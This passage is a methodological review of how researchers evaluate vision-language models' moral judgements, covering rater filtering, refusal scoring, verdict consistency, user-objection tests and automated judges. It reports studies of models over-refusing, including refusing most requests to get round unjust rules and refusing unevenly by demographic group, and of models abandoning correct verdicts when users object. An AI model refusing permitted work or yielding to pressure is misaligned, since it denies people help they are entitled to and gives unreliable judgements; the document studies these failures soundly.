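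The conclusion is probably right, but the filters inflate the human figures, because the held-out rater is one of the three who had to agree for a scenario to be kept. Suppose three people label every item by tossing a coin, and a researcher keeps only the items on which all three match. A held-out rater would then agree with the other two 100% of the time, but a fourth person tossing a coin would agree only half the time. The models are like the fourth person, because their answers did not affect which scenarios were kept.

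The formula used for the standard deviation can also affect which scenarios are removed. A scenario with ratings of 4, 4 and 2 has a standard deviation of 0.94 if the formula divides by the number of ratings, and 1.15 if it divides by one less, as statistical software often does. The first formula would keep the scenario and the second would remove it.

### Suspect ratings and raters

Removing careless ratings should bring labels closer to what people think, but a rule for detecting carelessness can favour one label over another, as when Roger and colleagues deleted ten closing "unclear" votes.

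It is usually reasonable to assume that a volunteer who ends by marking ten items in a row as unclear has lost interest. A volunteer who found a third of the items unclear would do this about once in 59,000 attempts. But some of MAGMA's answers were very bad, and a volunteer who found 80% of its answers unintelligible would do it about one time in nine. Deleting that volunteer's votes makes the items look clearer than they were, and leaves any item that only he rated without a rating.

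Roger and colleagues did not tell volunteers about the monitoring, because people who know they are being monitored may answer differently. This is defensible, but readers need to know how many votes the team deleted, and the paper does not report it. If the bot drew items evenly, fifty full batches would have covered about 1,440 different items, but the volunteers covered 1,108. Deleted votes, abandoned sessions or uneven draws could each have contributed to the difference.

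The team also watched for volunteers who consistently gave the opposite of the expected answer, and wanted raters with a "generally approved ethical vision". Like giving less weight to raters who disagree with the others, this criterion can penalise honest dissent, and it raises agreement among the raters who remain. Factual checks, such as asking whether a photograph shows a child or a dog, are safer because they identify raters who haven't looked at the photograph, whatever their ethical views.

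Studies also differ on what to do with raters who stop early. Roger and colleagues kept the ratings from unfinished sessions. *Histoires Morales* (2025), a French dataset for assessing moral alignment, disregarded unfinished batches. Discarding unfinished work excludes people who were losing interest, but also people who stopped because the material upset or confused them. On pictures of cruelty, the raters who finish may be more tolerant, and labels based only on their ratings would then be too lenient. Everyone in Roger and colleagues' second group finished, which the team attributed to the smaller number of unclear items. If they were right, discarding unfinished sessions in the first round would have excluded volunteers who had been given a confusing batch.

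### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model may decline to answer, or may answer in a form the scoring program can't read. Suppose two models face the same 1,000 moral questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 850 right. Model B refuses to answer 200 and gets 720 of the other 800 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers as a share of answered items | 85% | 90% |
| Right answers as a share of all items | 85% | 72% |
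| Share of all items if half the refused ones count as right | 85% | 82% |
| Worst-case bounds | 85% | 72% to 92% |

Model B scores higher than Model A if the researcher leaves out the refusals, but lower if the researcher counts them as wrong. To match A over all 1,000 items, B would need correct answers on 130 (65%) of the 200 items it refused.

The 90% and the 85% also come from different sets of items. Suppose A was right on 740 of the 800 items that B answered and on 110 of the 200 that B refused. On the items both answered, A would then score 92.5% to B's 90%, and B's apparent lead would come entirely from skipping the hard items. Whenever one model refuses more than another, researchers should therefore also compare them on the items both answered.

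*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, shows how much the treatment of refusals can change a result. The researchers measured how much the images helped by removing them and recording the drop in accuracy. Without the images, GPT-5 mini refused 20.3% of the questions, typically explaining that the figure was missing. The drop was 23.1 percentage points when refusals counted as wrong, 12.2 points when the refused questions were left out, and 18.1 points when the refused questions were credited with the accuracy the model reached when forced to guess. *JMed48k* reports the 23.1-point drop as the most conservative choice, although it is the largest of the three estimates of the images' benefit.

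#### Telling a refusal from a formatting problem

Scoring programs often count refusing to discuss a question and declining to give a rating as the same thing. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flagged 4.30% of its main trials as refusals and did not score them. In 118 of the 121 flagged responses from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model discussed the question seriously but declined to put a moral judgement on a numerical scale. Most of them concerned two dilemmas about assisted suicide. A reader who saw only the refusal count would think that the model had avoided the subject.

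*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) used two steps to read the answers. A program looked for the first appearance of "Option A" or "Option B", and a language model then examined whatever the program could not read. The researchers excluded the answers that were still unclear, which were under 2% in every condition and so can shift a score by at most two points. The first step could also misread answers, because some of the prompts asked for reasoning before the answer. If a response first explained why Option A is tempting and then chose Option B, the program would record it as A, and the exclusion rate would not include the error.

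*Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026), which covers about nine million responses from vision-language models, used a language model to detect refusals because they take too many forms for fixed rules. The researchers applied each classification to every identical response to the same prompt, so one mistake about a common short answer could have affected thousands of responses. To prevent this, they counted any response that exactly matched an allowed label as answered, without using the language model.

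#### Refusals that depend on the picture

Leaving out refusals changes the mix of items if a model refuses some kinds more often than others. *VISTA* (2026) compared how often six vision-language models refused questions about people from five demographic groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group.

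If a test had 100 pictures of each group, dropping Qwen2-VL's refusals would leave about 49 pictures of Asian people and 65 of Black people. An average over the remaining answers would give less weight to Asian people and hide that the model refuses more often for pictures of them. The reason given in the refusals was mostly that one should not judge people by their appearance. That is a decent principle, but a model should apply it equally to everyone.

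The format of the question can also affect refusals. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 0.55% of one set of moral dilemmas when they were presented as text and 0.06% when they were presented as images. On a simpler set, it refused 1.06% as text and 0.51% as images. These differences are too small to matter much for an accuracy score, but they suggest that a refusal rate measured on text may not apply to images.

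### When a refusal is the right answer

A refusal is sometimes the best answer, so not every refusal should be counted as wrong. For example, a photograph of a man kneeling beside a bicycle with bolt cutters doesn't show whether he is a thief or an owner who has lost his key. If a model is asked whether he is doing wrong, it should say that it can't tell.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies questions that can't be answered from the image, and separates refusals based on missing evidence from other refusals. A total refusal rate alone would count an explanation of what the picture doesn't show the same as a stock phrase about being unable to help. The researchers also flag responses that refuse but also make a real attempt to answer. For example, a model might say that it can't judge a man with a bicycle and then call him a thief, and a program that checked only the opening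 phrase would miss the accusation.

A refusal can also be the right answer when the request is unethical. If a user uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks for the cruellest possible caption, the ethical answer is to decline. Leaving that refusal out would give the model no credit for it.

In other cases the refusal itself is the moral failure. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 language model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even where helping posed no separate safety risk. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reasons that undermined the rule but still declined to help. The figures depend on the researchers' judgement of which rules deserve obedience, and on a language model that classified the responses. Some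 of that judgement is hard to dispute, though, because a model is not neutral if it helps people obey an unjust rule but never helps them escape it.

An answer-rating design can handle refusals easily, because raters can judge them like any other answer. A verdict design needs preparation. The two-option prompt that Lin and colleagues used, for example, has no option for saying that the picture doesn't settle the matter. Researchers could add "cannot tell" as an option and ask raters in advance which items deserve it. They could then score a refusal as right on those items and wrong on the others, and report unreadable answers separately as format problems.

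### Whether to leave out unclear items

One reason to leave out unclear items is that if raters can't tell what a picture shows or what an answer means, their label is close to a coin toss. If 300 of 1,000 items had such labels, a model that was right on 95% of the rest would score 81.5% on the whole set, and any difference between two models on the clear items would shrink by 30%. Unclear items also use up raters' time and patience. Roger and colleagues set theirs aside so that new volunteers could concentrate on items worth rating, and said they might bring the unclear ones back later.

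The strongest reason to keep unclear items is that the model is sometimes at fault, as when MAGMA responded to a question about a picture with a string of words about beer and gratitude. Leaving out such answers rewards a model for failing to make sense. Suppose a model gives 600 ethical answers and 400 unethical ones, for a score of 60%. If 300 of the unethical answers had instead been gibberish that raters marked unclear, its score would have been 600 out of 700, or 86%. The same reason applies to the 208 answers without Latin letters that Roger and colleagues dropped before any rating, because such answers don't help the user.

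Keeping unclear items also matters because users sometimes send unclear pictures. A user might send a blurred photograph of two people struggling and ask whether to step in. An evaluator who has removed every such image can't say how the model would respond.

Researchers can resolve much of this conflict by recording what was unclear. Raters can judge the image and the question before they see any model's answer. If either is unclear, researchers can leave the item out of the main score for every model and use it to test whether models admit uncertainty. If only the answer is unclear, the answer should stay in the total and count as a failure. A fourth button marked "the answer makes no sense" would have let Roger and colleagues' volunteers make this distinction.

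Researchers should set the rules for leaving data out before they see any model's score, so that they can't choose exclusions that give the result they want. They should report how many items, ratings and responses were lost at each step and why, and release the excluded items with their ratings. The main table should show the score on all eligible items next to the score on the clear ones, with worst-case bounds for anything whose label is unknown.

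Volunteers rated 1,108 items in Roger and colleagues' dataset, of which 33% were labelled "ethical", 35% "unethical" and 32% "unclear". The unclear items include 319 that the team set aside after the first round. Of the 755 items with a clear label, 49% were "ethical". Depending on how the 319 would have been labelled, the share of ethical items among all those rated could be anywhere from 33% to 62%. Another 208 answers contained no Latin letters and were never shown to volunteers.

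## Whether the model gives the same verdict twice

The model's verdicts can be inconsistent even if the human labels are sound and nothing has been left out. Suppose a model sees a photograph of a man smashing the window of a parked car and calls this morally wrong. To test whether the verdict is stable, a researcher could send the same picture and question again. She could also present the situation in another form, by swapping the answer options or replacing the picture with a written description, or tell the model that she disagrees and see whether it changes its verdict.

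Researchers describe all of these as tests of consistency or robustness, but a changed verdict isn't always a fault. If the researcher adds that a dog is dying of heat inside the car, the model's verdict ought to change.

| What the researcher changes | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| The order of the answer options | No |
| The wording or the language | No, if the meaning survives |
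| A slight crop or rotation of the picture | No, if everything relevant stays visible |
| A written description replaces the picture | No, if it states every relevant fact |
| New background about the people or the place | Yes, if it is a good reason |
| The user objects without giving a reason | Rarely |
| The user objects and points out a missed fact | Often |

A model that judges everything morally wrong never changes its verdict, so an evaluator also needs to test changes that should alter the verdict. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes two versions of each scene, both with a speech bubble, and in the second version the speaker says something harmless. A model that ignored the words would give both versions the same verdict and be right about only one.

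### Asking again

MM-MoralBench is a later version of the 2024 benchmark M³oralBench. Yan and colleagues started from 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing that psychologists use in research. GPT-4o wrote ten variants of each, with different people and places, which gave 1,160 scenarios. An image generator drew the scenes. The models' three tasks were to say whether the behaviour is morally wrong, name the principle it violates (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty), and choose which of two lines to say in the speaker's place.

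The team asked each model every question five times and scored its most frequent answer. They used temperature 1.0, at which a model picks each option in proportion to the probability it assigns to it. They tested 27 models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini-1.5-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and 23 open models from families such as Qwen, InternVL, GLM and DeepSeek. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 77.1% across the three tasks, compared with 38.1% for guessing. These figures may not hold for newer models.

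Taking the most frequent of five answers makes an inconsistent model look more consistent than it is. Suppose a model picks the right one of two options 60% of the time. The majority of five answers is then right 68% of the time, but two single answers agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more often than two coin tosses.

| One answer is right | Majority of five is right | Two answers agree | All five agree |
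|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 52% | 9% |
| 70% | 84% | 58% | 17% |
| 80% | 94% | 68% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 82% | 59% |

Two different models could therefore both score 68%. One always gives the same verdict on a given scenario and is right about 68% of the scenarios. The other has a 60% chance of being right each time it judges a scenario, so two people who ask it about the same picture will get opposite verdicts nearly half the time.

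When a model is usually wrong, taking the majority of its answers makes it wrong more consistently, as happens with raters who share a prejudice. On the task with seven options, five answers can also split two, two and one, and the paper gives no rule for such ties.

The same five answers could show how consistent the model is. The share of pairs that match, or raw agreement, estimates how often two users would get the same verdict. Yan and colleagues had these answers but don't report how often they agreed.

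A model that reasons before it answers can waver within a single response. In one example from Yan and colleagues, a man on a train says that he will take the seat next to a woman. Qwen3-VL-8B called this acceptable. The version that reasons at length went back and forth over whether the man had bad intentions, and settled on "morally wrong". On the judgement task, this version's reasoning was 39% longer on average when its verdict was wrong. Yan and colleagues see a risk of overthinking, but the extra length doesn't show that reasoning caused the mistakes, because hard scenarios would produce both longer reasoning and more errors.

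### Temperature 0

Many researchers set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token. This hides the model's uncertainty. If a model answers with a single letter and gives "A" a probability of 51%, it will answer "A" every time, just as it would at 99%.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical output either. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The difference is tiny and can change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. "A" and "B" are most likely to be nearly tied on the moral questions where the model favours neither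 answer strongly. If the model reasons before answering, one changed word can also change the rest of the response.

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, ran everything at temperature 0 to make the output deterministic. They report that one model, InternVL3.5-38B, reversed its verdicts 60.83% of the time in one table and 61.00% in another, a difference of one picture in 600. This may be a copying error, but a rerun in which one verdict changed would produce the same difference. Sending every item twice and reporting how many verdicts differ would be an easy way to settle such doubts.

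### The same situation in another form

Yan and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how far each model favoured one position. Their measure is 0 if a model picks all positions equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one. GPT-5 scored 0.02 and Gemini-2.5-Pro 0.03, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.44 and DeepSeek-VL2-40B 0.51. On a two-option question, a score of 0.51 would mean picking the same position about 75% of the time.

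Randomising the order of the options stops this bias from pushing the score in one direction, but an answer that depends on position is still useless as a moral verdict. The measure also misses biases that cancel out, such as favouring "A" in scenes of cruelty and "B" in scenes of disloyalty. Asking every question in both orders would reveal them.

They also gave ten models written descriptions instead of the pictures. The average score of mPLUG-Owl2, an older open model, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%, while GPT-5's fell from 77.1% to 72.8%. They attributed an error to a model's vision if it failed on the picture but succeeded on the description, and to its moral reasoning if it failed on both. They concluded that larger models are better at vision but hardly better at moral reasoning.

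This method needs a correction for inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a model sees perfectly well and has a 60% chance of picking the right option, whether an item is shown as a picture or as text. If we take the majority of five answers, it gets 32% of the pictures wrong. It gets 68% of those items right as text, by chance. The method would attribute about two thirds of the model's errors to its vision, although vision caused none of them.

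Rewording the scenarios changed the models' scores more than their ranking. When Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the scenarios instead of GPT-4o, the two sets of results correlated at 0.992, but GPT-5 lost four points and InternVL3-38B nearly six. In Chinese, GPT-5's score fell from 77.1% to 71.3% and GPT-4o's from 72.6% to 56.3%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to linguistic and cultural differences. Custom might affect how a pupil's rudeness to a teacher is judged, but cheating in an exam is no more acceptable in Chinese than in English, and a fall of 16 points is too large to excuse as cultural sensitivity.

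All of these comparisons use total scores, which can hide changed verdicts. If 60 verdicts in 1,000 go from right to wrong and another 60 go from wrong to right, the score stays the same even though 12% of the verdicts have changed.

#### A dilemma as text and as a picture

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* compares text and pictures more closely. The researchers built a program that generates dilemmas such as the runaway trolley, and used it to make 84,240 samples. They presented the dilemmas as plain text, as a picture in the style of a sandbox video game with the description printed in it, and as the model's own written account of that picture. They tested LLaVA-v1.6-34B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, LLaMA-3.2-90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash.

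One experiment varied only the numbers of people saved and sacrificed. LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act in about 10% of text cases when ten people would die to save one, and in about 60% when one would die to save ten. When the cases were presented as pictures, it chose to act in 30% to 35% of them regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B chose to act in about 10% of text cases and nearly all picture cases. Qwen3-VL-32B was steadier than the smaller Qwen model, and Gemini-2.5-flash was also fairly steady in this experiment.

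The third form is a useful control for the extra detail in the scenes. Most models responded to their own written accounts much as they did to the original text, so that detail is unlikely to explain why the numbers stopped affecting their judgements.

In another experiment, acting would benefit the person making the decision. This benefit made LLaVA-v1.6-34B somewhat less willing to act in text (log odds of −0.17) but more willing with pictures (+0.46).

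The researchers say the text and the picture always show the same moral situation. They also checked that the models could copy out the printed description with over 95% similarity. But their program added random objects to the scenes. Most of these would be irrelevant, but a ladder beside a pit could suggest that the victims might climb out.

The answer format raises a larger doubt, because every question required a "yes" or a "no". A model that tends to say "yes" whenever it receives a picture would appear willing to sacrifice people. That tendency would explain LLaVA-v1.6-34B's insensitivity to the number of people at stake just as well as the researchers' suggestion that pictures bypass its safety training does. Wording half of the questions so that "yes" means refusing to act would distinguish between the two explanations.

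#### Five changes to MORALISE

*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* changes items from MORALISE in five ways and counts how often a model's verdict flips. It tests 23 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma 3 series. The table averages the published results over MORALISE's three moral domains (personal, interpersonal and societal).

| Change | Verdicts that flipped | Same moral content? |
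|---|---|---|
| Invented background added to the text | 42.5% | Often not |
| The same background printed on the picture | 24.7% | Often not |
| A tick or a cross in the corner of the picture | 12.5% | Yes |
| The model's answer begun for it, with the opposite verdict | 62.8% | Yes |
| A user denying the verdict up to five times | 59.1% | Yes |

The paper presents all five as leaving the moral situation unchanged. In its example of invented background, the text adds that a refugee is a thief, which doesn't make it acceptable to take away her children and leave them without care. But another model wrote the backgrounds, and it was instructed to invent a setting that would reverse the scene's moral status. A background in which the man at the car window is rescuing a dog would have followed those instructions, and a model would have been right to change its verdict. To interpret these flips,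 the researchers would need people to judge the scenes again with the background included.

This flaw doesn't account for the models' inconsistency. The average over all five changes is 40.3%, and it rises to 44.8% without the two background changes. Both averages depend on the choice of changes, so neither means much by itself.

The tick and the cross are the cleanest test, because a mark in the corner of a photograph gives the model no reason to change its verdict. A plain grey square in the same corner would show how many verdicts change because of the symbol's meaning and how many would change after any small disturbance. A low rate of change isn't always a good sign. LLaVA-1.5-7B changed only about 2% of its verdicts, and the researchers think this is because it makes little use of pictures.

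Writing the start of the model's answer is a narrower test. The model must then either continue consistently or contradict words already attributed to it, so a changed verdict may show only that it writes coherent text. Developers can control the start of an answer, but people using an ordinary chat service usually can't.

Invented background flipped 44.6% of verdicts about society, which involve ideas such as justice and responsibility, compared with 42.3% of interpersonal verdicts and 40.7% of personal ones. The researchers conclude that societal verdicts are the least stable, but the differences between domains are small. Individual topics varied more, from 53% for reciprocity and 51% for respect to 34% for justice and 30% for harm. Justice is thus one of the steadiest topics in the domain that the researchers rank as least stable. The low figure for harm may mean that added background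 has less effect on models' verdicts about hurting people, or that it is harder to invent a setting in which hurting someone is acceptable.

### When the user objects

An objection without a reason is weak evidence that the verdict was wrong. Rechecking the picture may be reasonable, but the model should change its verdict only if the second check reveals something new.

In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, the objection included an instruction to give a particular answer, so a model might comply without revising its judgement. Most changes of answer came within the first two rounds, even when the researchers allowed ten.

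Larger models were not consistently less likely to change their verdicts after denial, and how a company trains its models appears to matter more than their size. In the Qwen2.5-VL series, the share of verdicts that flipped rose from 71% at 3 billion parameters to 77% at 7 billion and 88% at 32 billion. In the InternVL3 series, it fell from 50% at 2 billion parameters to 14% at 38 billion. In the Qwen3-VL series, the smallest model flipped most often (81%), but the largest (70%) flipped more often than the two in between.

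Rabby and colleagues tested whether a model improves its judgements by changing them when a user disagrees. They used 1,264 MORALISE pictures without their captions and 600 pictures from MM-MoralBench. A model first judged each picture, and a user then disagreed without offering new evidence. The thirteen models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen-VL-Max, two sizes each of Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B.

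On average, the models reversed 23% of their verdicts on MORALISE and 33% on MM-MoralBench. The range was wide. On MORALISE, GPT-4o reversed 2.5% and InternVL3.5-38B reversed 66%. Adding up the published counts for all thirteen models gives the following totals:

| | MORALISE | MM-MoralBench |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts abandoned | 2,827 | 1,076 |
| Errors corrected | 1,369 | 1,495 |

Objections did harm on one dataset and some good on the other, but this is weak evidence about the models' moral sense. A model that reverses 40% of its verdicts at random loses 320 right verdicts and corrects 80 errors if it was right on 800 of 1,000 items. If it was right on only 400, it loses 160 and corrects 240. Most of the models were right on fewer than half of the MM-MoralBench pictures, so they had more errors to correct than right verdicts to lose.

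Rabby and colleagues therefore also report two rates: the share of right verdicts that a model changes and the share of wrong ones that it corrects. On MORALISE, Qwen-VL-Max changed 17% of its right verdicts and corrected 50% of its wrong ones, which suggests that it tended to change verdicts that there was reason to doubt. InternVL3.5-38B changed 61% of its right verdicts and corrected 72% of its wrong ones, and the share of pictures it judged correctly fell from 61% to 52% after the objections.

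In this experiment the user objected to every verdict, so an objection was no evidence that the verdict was wrong. Real users probably object more often when the model is wrong. The experiment may therefore make a model that changes its verdict after an objection look worse than it would in use.

A single count of reversals also combines several kinds of behaviour. GPT-4o appears to have abandoned 264 correct verdicts on MORALISE, yet it reversed its verdict on only about 32 pictures. Its "undecided" answers rose from 22% to 45%, so in most of the 264 cases it seems to have withdrawn its verdict without adopting the user's. Qwen2-VL-2B called nearly every MORALISE picture morally wrong after an objection, including those it had already called wrong. Deference does not explain its answers on those pictures, because it kept its verdict despite the user's objection.

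Some reversals would have happened without any objection. Rabby and colleagues tested one remedy that removes the conversation and shows the model five fresh versions of the task: the original picture with a reworded question, and slightly cropped, mirrored, rotated and higher-contrast copies. If enough of the five verdicts agree, the majority verdict replaces the first one. With this remedy, InternVL3.5-38B changed 7% of its verdicts on MORALISE instead of 66%, so almost all of its reversals depended on the objection.

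For Qwen3-VL-8B, which was used only in follow-up tests, the figures were 3.8% without the user's objection and 6.2% with it. Deference can't explain the first figure, so more than half of this model's apparent deference may have been ordinary inconsistency. The small edits were mostly harmless, but mirroring an MM-MoralBench picture also reverses the text in its speech bubble, which often contains the whole moral point.

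The tone of the objection mattered. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B reversed its verdicts on 41% of the full set of pictures after strong disagreement, but on none of 130 pictures after a milder, suggestive message. A reversal rate therefore applies only to the kind of objection used to measure it.

### Putting an error bar on the score

A score also depends on which items happen to be in the test. If a model is right on a share p of N independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

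1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

The leading scores that Lin and colleagues report on MORALISE include 89.55% and 89.35%. With 2,481 items, each score has a margin of error of about ±1.2 percentage points, six times the gap between them.

The margins don't settle the comparison, because both models answered the same items. Both tend to get a hard item wrong, and a paired test takes this into account. *McNemar's test* uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether they favour one model more than chance would.

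Suppose one model leads another by 25 items out of 2,481, or one percentage point. If the leader alone was right on 45 items and the other model alone was right on 20, the lead is about 3.1 standard errors and very unlikely to be luck. If those counts were 175 and 150, the lead is only 1.4 standard errors. The scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each item, or at least these two counts, to tell the cases apart.

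The gap between 89.55% and 89.35% is about five items. The evidence for the higher-scoring model would be strongest if the two models differed on only five items and it got all five right. If each model were equally likely to be the correct one on each item, the same model would be right on all five with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so no paired test could rank these two models on this dataset.

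Rabby and colleagues used the same test to compare each model's verdicts before and after the objection. On MORALISE, GPT-4o mini lost 32 correct verdicts and gained 15, a difference that remained significant after they corrected for making 26 comparisons. Such corrections also matter when ranking models. Lin and colleagues' 19 models make 171 pairs, and without one, about nine pairs would differ "significantly" at the 5% level even if all the models were equally good.

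The formula gives too small a margin when items resemble one another. GPT-5 was right on 77.0% of the 2,320 judgement items in MM-MoralBench, and Gemini-1.5-Pro came second with 73.1%. Treating the items as independent gives GPT-5 a margin of 1.7 points, but all the items come from 116 original descriptions. If a model were always right or always wrong on every variant of a description, the test would effectively contain only 116 items and the margin would be 7.7 points. The true margin lies between these two figures, and a researcher can estimate it by resampling whole descriptions with all their variants.

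Margins of this kind account only for chance in which items were in the test. GPT-5's average over the three tasks fell by four points when another model rewrote the scenarios, and nobody could have predicted this from its results on the first version. To account for such shifts, an evaluator can run several equivalent versions of the test, with different wordings and both orders of the options, and calculate the margin from the variation between versions as well as between items.

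## Models used in place of human raters

Yang and colleagues wanted to answer five yes-or-no questions about each of 21,708 responses. At one minute per response, this would have taken a single expert about nine working weeks. Their three experts therefore rated 200 responses, and two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated all 21,708. A model used this way is called an *automated judge*. Automated judges are most useful in answer-rating designs, where every new model produces new answers to rate, but the judges' errors become part of the score.

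### Two early classifiers

Roger and colleagues collected their volunteers' labels partly to build such a judge, and they tried two programs. One was RoBERTa-large, a text classifier that other researchers had trained on common-sense moral judgements. It read MAGMA's question and answer without the picture and gave a score from 0 (ethical) to 1 (unethical). The team counted scores below 0.4 as "ethical", scores above 0.6 as "unethical" and the rest as "unclear". The classifier matched the volunteers' label 52% of the time.

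The other program was a small neural network that received both the text and the image. The team trained it on the volunteers' labels, and it matched 55% of the labels in the test set.

A program that always answered "unethical" would have scored 49%, because 386 of the 789 items had that label. The text classifier's 52% was not clearly better, since the margin of error with 789 items is about 3.5 points. The paper doesn't give the size of the network's test set. If that set contained a fifth of the items, the margin of error on the network's 55% would be about 8 points.

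Both figures are hard to interpret because many of the labels rest on one rating. If each volunteer was right 80% of the time, a perfect classifier would match about 82% of the labels, and a score of 55% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 58%. If volunteers were right 60% of the time, the same score would correspond to a true accuracy of about 73%. The network was also trained on these labels, so its score doesn't show how accurate it could have been with better ones.

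Roger and colleagues took the text classifier's low score as a sign that their items require the image. Their cutoffs explain at least part of that low score. The classifier gave 35% of the items a score between 0.45 and 0.5, which counted as "unclear", but only 34 items had that label, so it was wrong on at least 30% of the items for this reason alone. To reach 52% overall, it must have matched the label on at least 73% of the items it classified as ethical or unethical, which is surprisingly good without the images. Training the small network twice, with and without the image, would have better tested whether the image mattered.

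### How a judge produces a rating

An evaluator who wants a judge to rate MAGMA's refusal to help the old lady across the street first writes a *rubric*, which defines the labels. If the rubric asked only whether an answer is ethical, the judge would have to supply the definition. Yang and colleagues' instructions ran to about 540 lines, with worked examples. Under them, describing documented detention as "vocational training" counted as advancing the government's narrative, but neutrally stating that a court had convicted someone of "inciting subversion" did not.

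The evaluator then chooses what to give the judge model. Yang and colleagues supplied the image, the prompt, the response and a list of facts that a good response should convey. *EviSafe* (2026), a safety test for vision-language models, gives its judge the test's own annotation of each scene but not the image.

The prompt also specifies the output format. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), the judge has to examine the image, evaluate the response and finish with "Score:" and a number, which a short program can extract. Yang and colleagues required a structured record with a reason and exact quotations from the response. A program can check that the quotations appear in the response, which catches invented evidence but not poor judgement.

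Finally, people rate a sample of the same answers, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's. The human raters should not see the judge's verdicts before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which would have biased the human labels towards agreeing with it.

### How well judges agree with people

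Recent validations differ widely. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) checked safety judgements of responses in ten languages. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared judges with and without reference answers. The kappa for Yang and colleagues in the table is calculated from their published counts.

| Study and task | Human-rated sample | Raw agreement | Kappa |
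|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: what an explanation relies on (five labels) | 200 | 71.5% | 0.61 |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva: whom a reply blames (five labels) | 59 | 47.5% and 55.9% | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Yang and colleagues: advancing the government's narrative (Claude Opus 4.7) | 200 | 87% | 0.51 |
| *EviSafe*: the decision in a model's response | 200 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| *Lingua-SafetyBench*: safety (GPT-5) | 3,840 | 93.4% | not given |
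| *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*: safety | not given | not given | 0.20–0.30 without reference answers, 0.45–0.55 with them |

Park and colleagues' judge, which they call a verifier, reads a model's explanation of a moral rating and classifies the rating as depending on the text, the image, both, neither or an invented visual detail. It doesn't make moral judgements itself. The 71.5% is for GPT-4o. The newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 74.0% and 72.5%, so a stronger judge helped little. Most disagreements were between "image" and "both". On the simpler question of whether the image mattered, the newer judges matched people's answers about 84% of the time.

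Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used GPT-4.1-mini as their classifier. Two people who sorted the same replies agreed with each other (kappa 0.59) more than the classifier agreed with either of them. The classifier put 40% of the replies under "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for the people, probably because it treated cautious advice as a refusal to judge.

With only two categories, the classifier's kappa rose to between 0.79 and 0.90, but this comparison may leave out the hard cases. The two people's published agreement on two categories, 88.7%, is 47 out of 53, and no whole number out of 59 gives that percentage. Six of the 59 items therefore seem to be missing, perhaps those without a verdict. If the classifier's figures also leave out every reply it put under "no verdict", they are based on only about 35 items.

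A judge model can have high raw agreement with people and still miss many of the responses it is meant to flag. The majority of Yang and colleagues' experts said that 41 of the 200 responses advanced the government's narrative. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 18 of these, along with three others. It still agreed with the experts on 87% of the responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 79.5%. The 93.4% agreement in *Lingua-SafetyBench* is similarly hard to interpret without the share of responses that people considered unsafe.

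Judge models seem to do much better when they have reference answers. In the Japanese study, reference answers raised kappa from at most 0.30 to at least 0.45, though people still agreed with each other much more. The *EviSafe* judge had the annotated answers and reached 0.89. A judge with an answer key mostly has to compare two texts, which is easier than making a moral judgement, but it will repeat any mistake in the key. For example, if the key allows a teacher to tie a left-handed child's hand to the desk, a judge that follows it will mark a model wrong for objecting.

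Judge models may not be interchangeable, even if they show good agreement on one dataset. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) found that three existing safety judges often reached different decisions about the same request or response. One of the three reads only text, which may account for some of the disagreement.

### Whether the judge uses the image

A model judge that doesn't use the image can't tell reading a book on a sofa from reading one at the wheel of a car. Many judges may have this weakness. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites a finding that giving judges the image raised their accuracy by less than 5% on VL-RewardBench, a test of multimodal judges.

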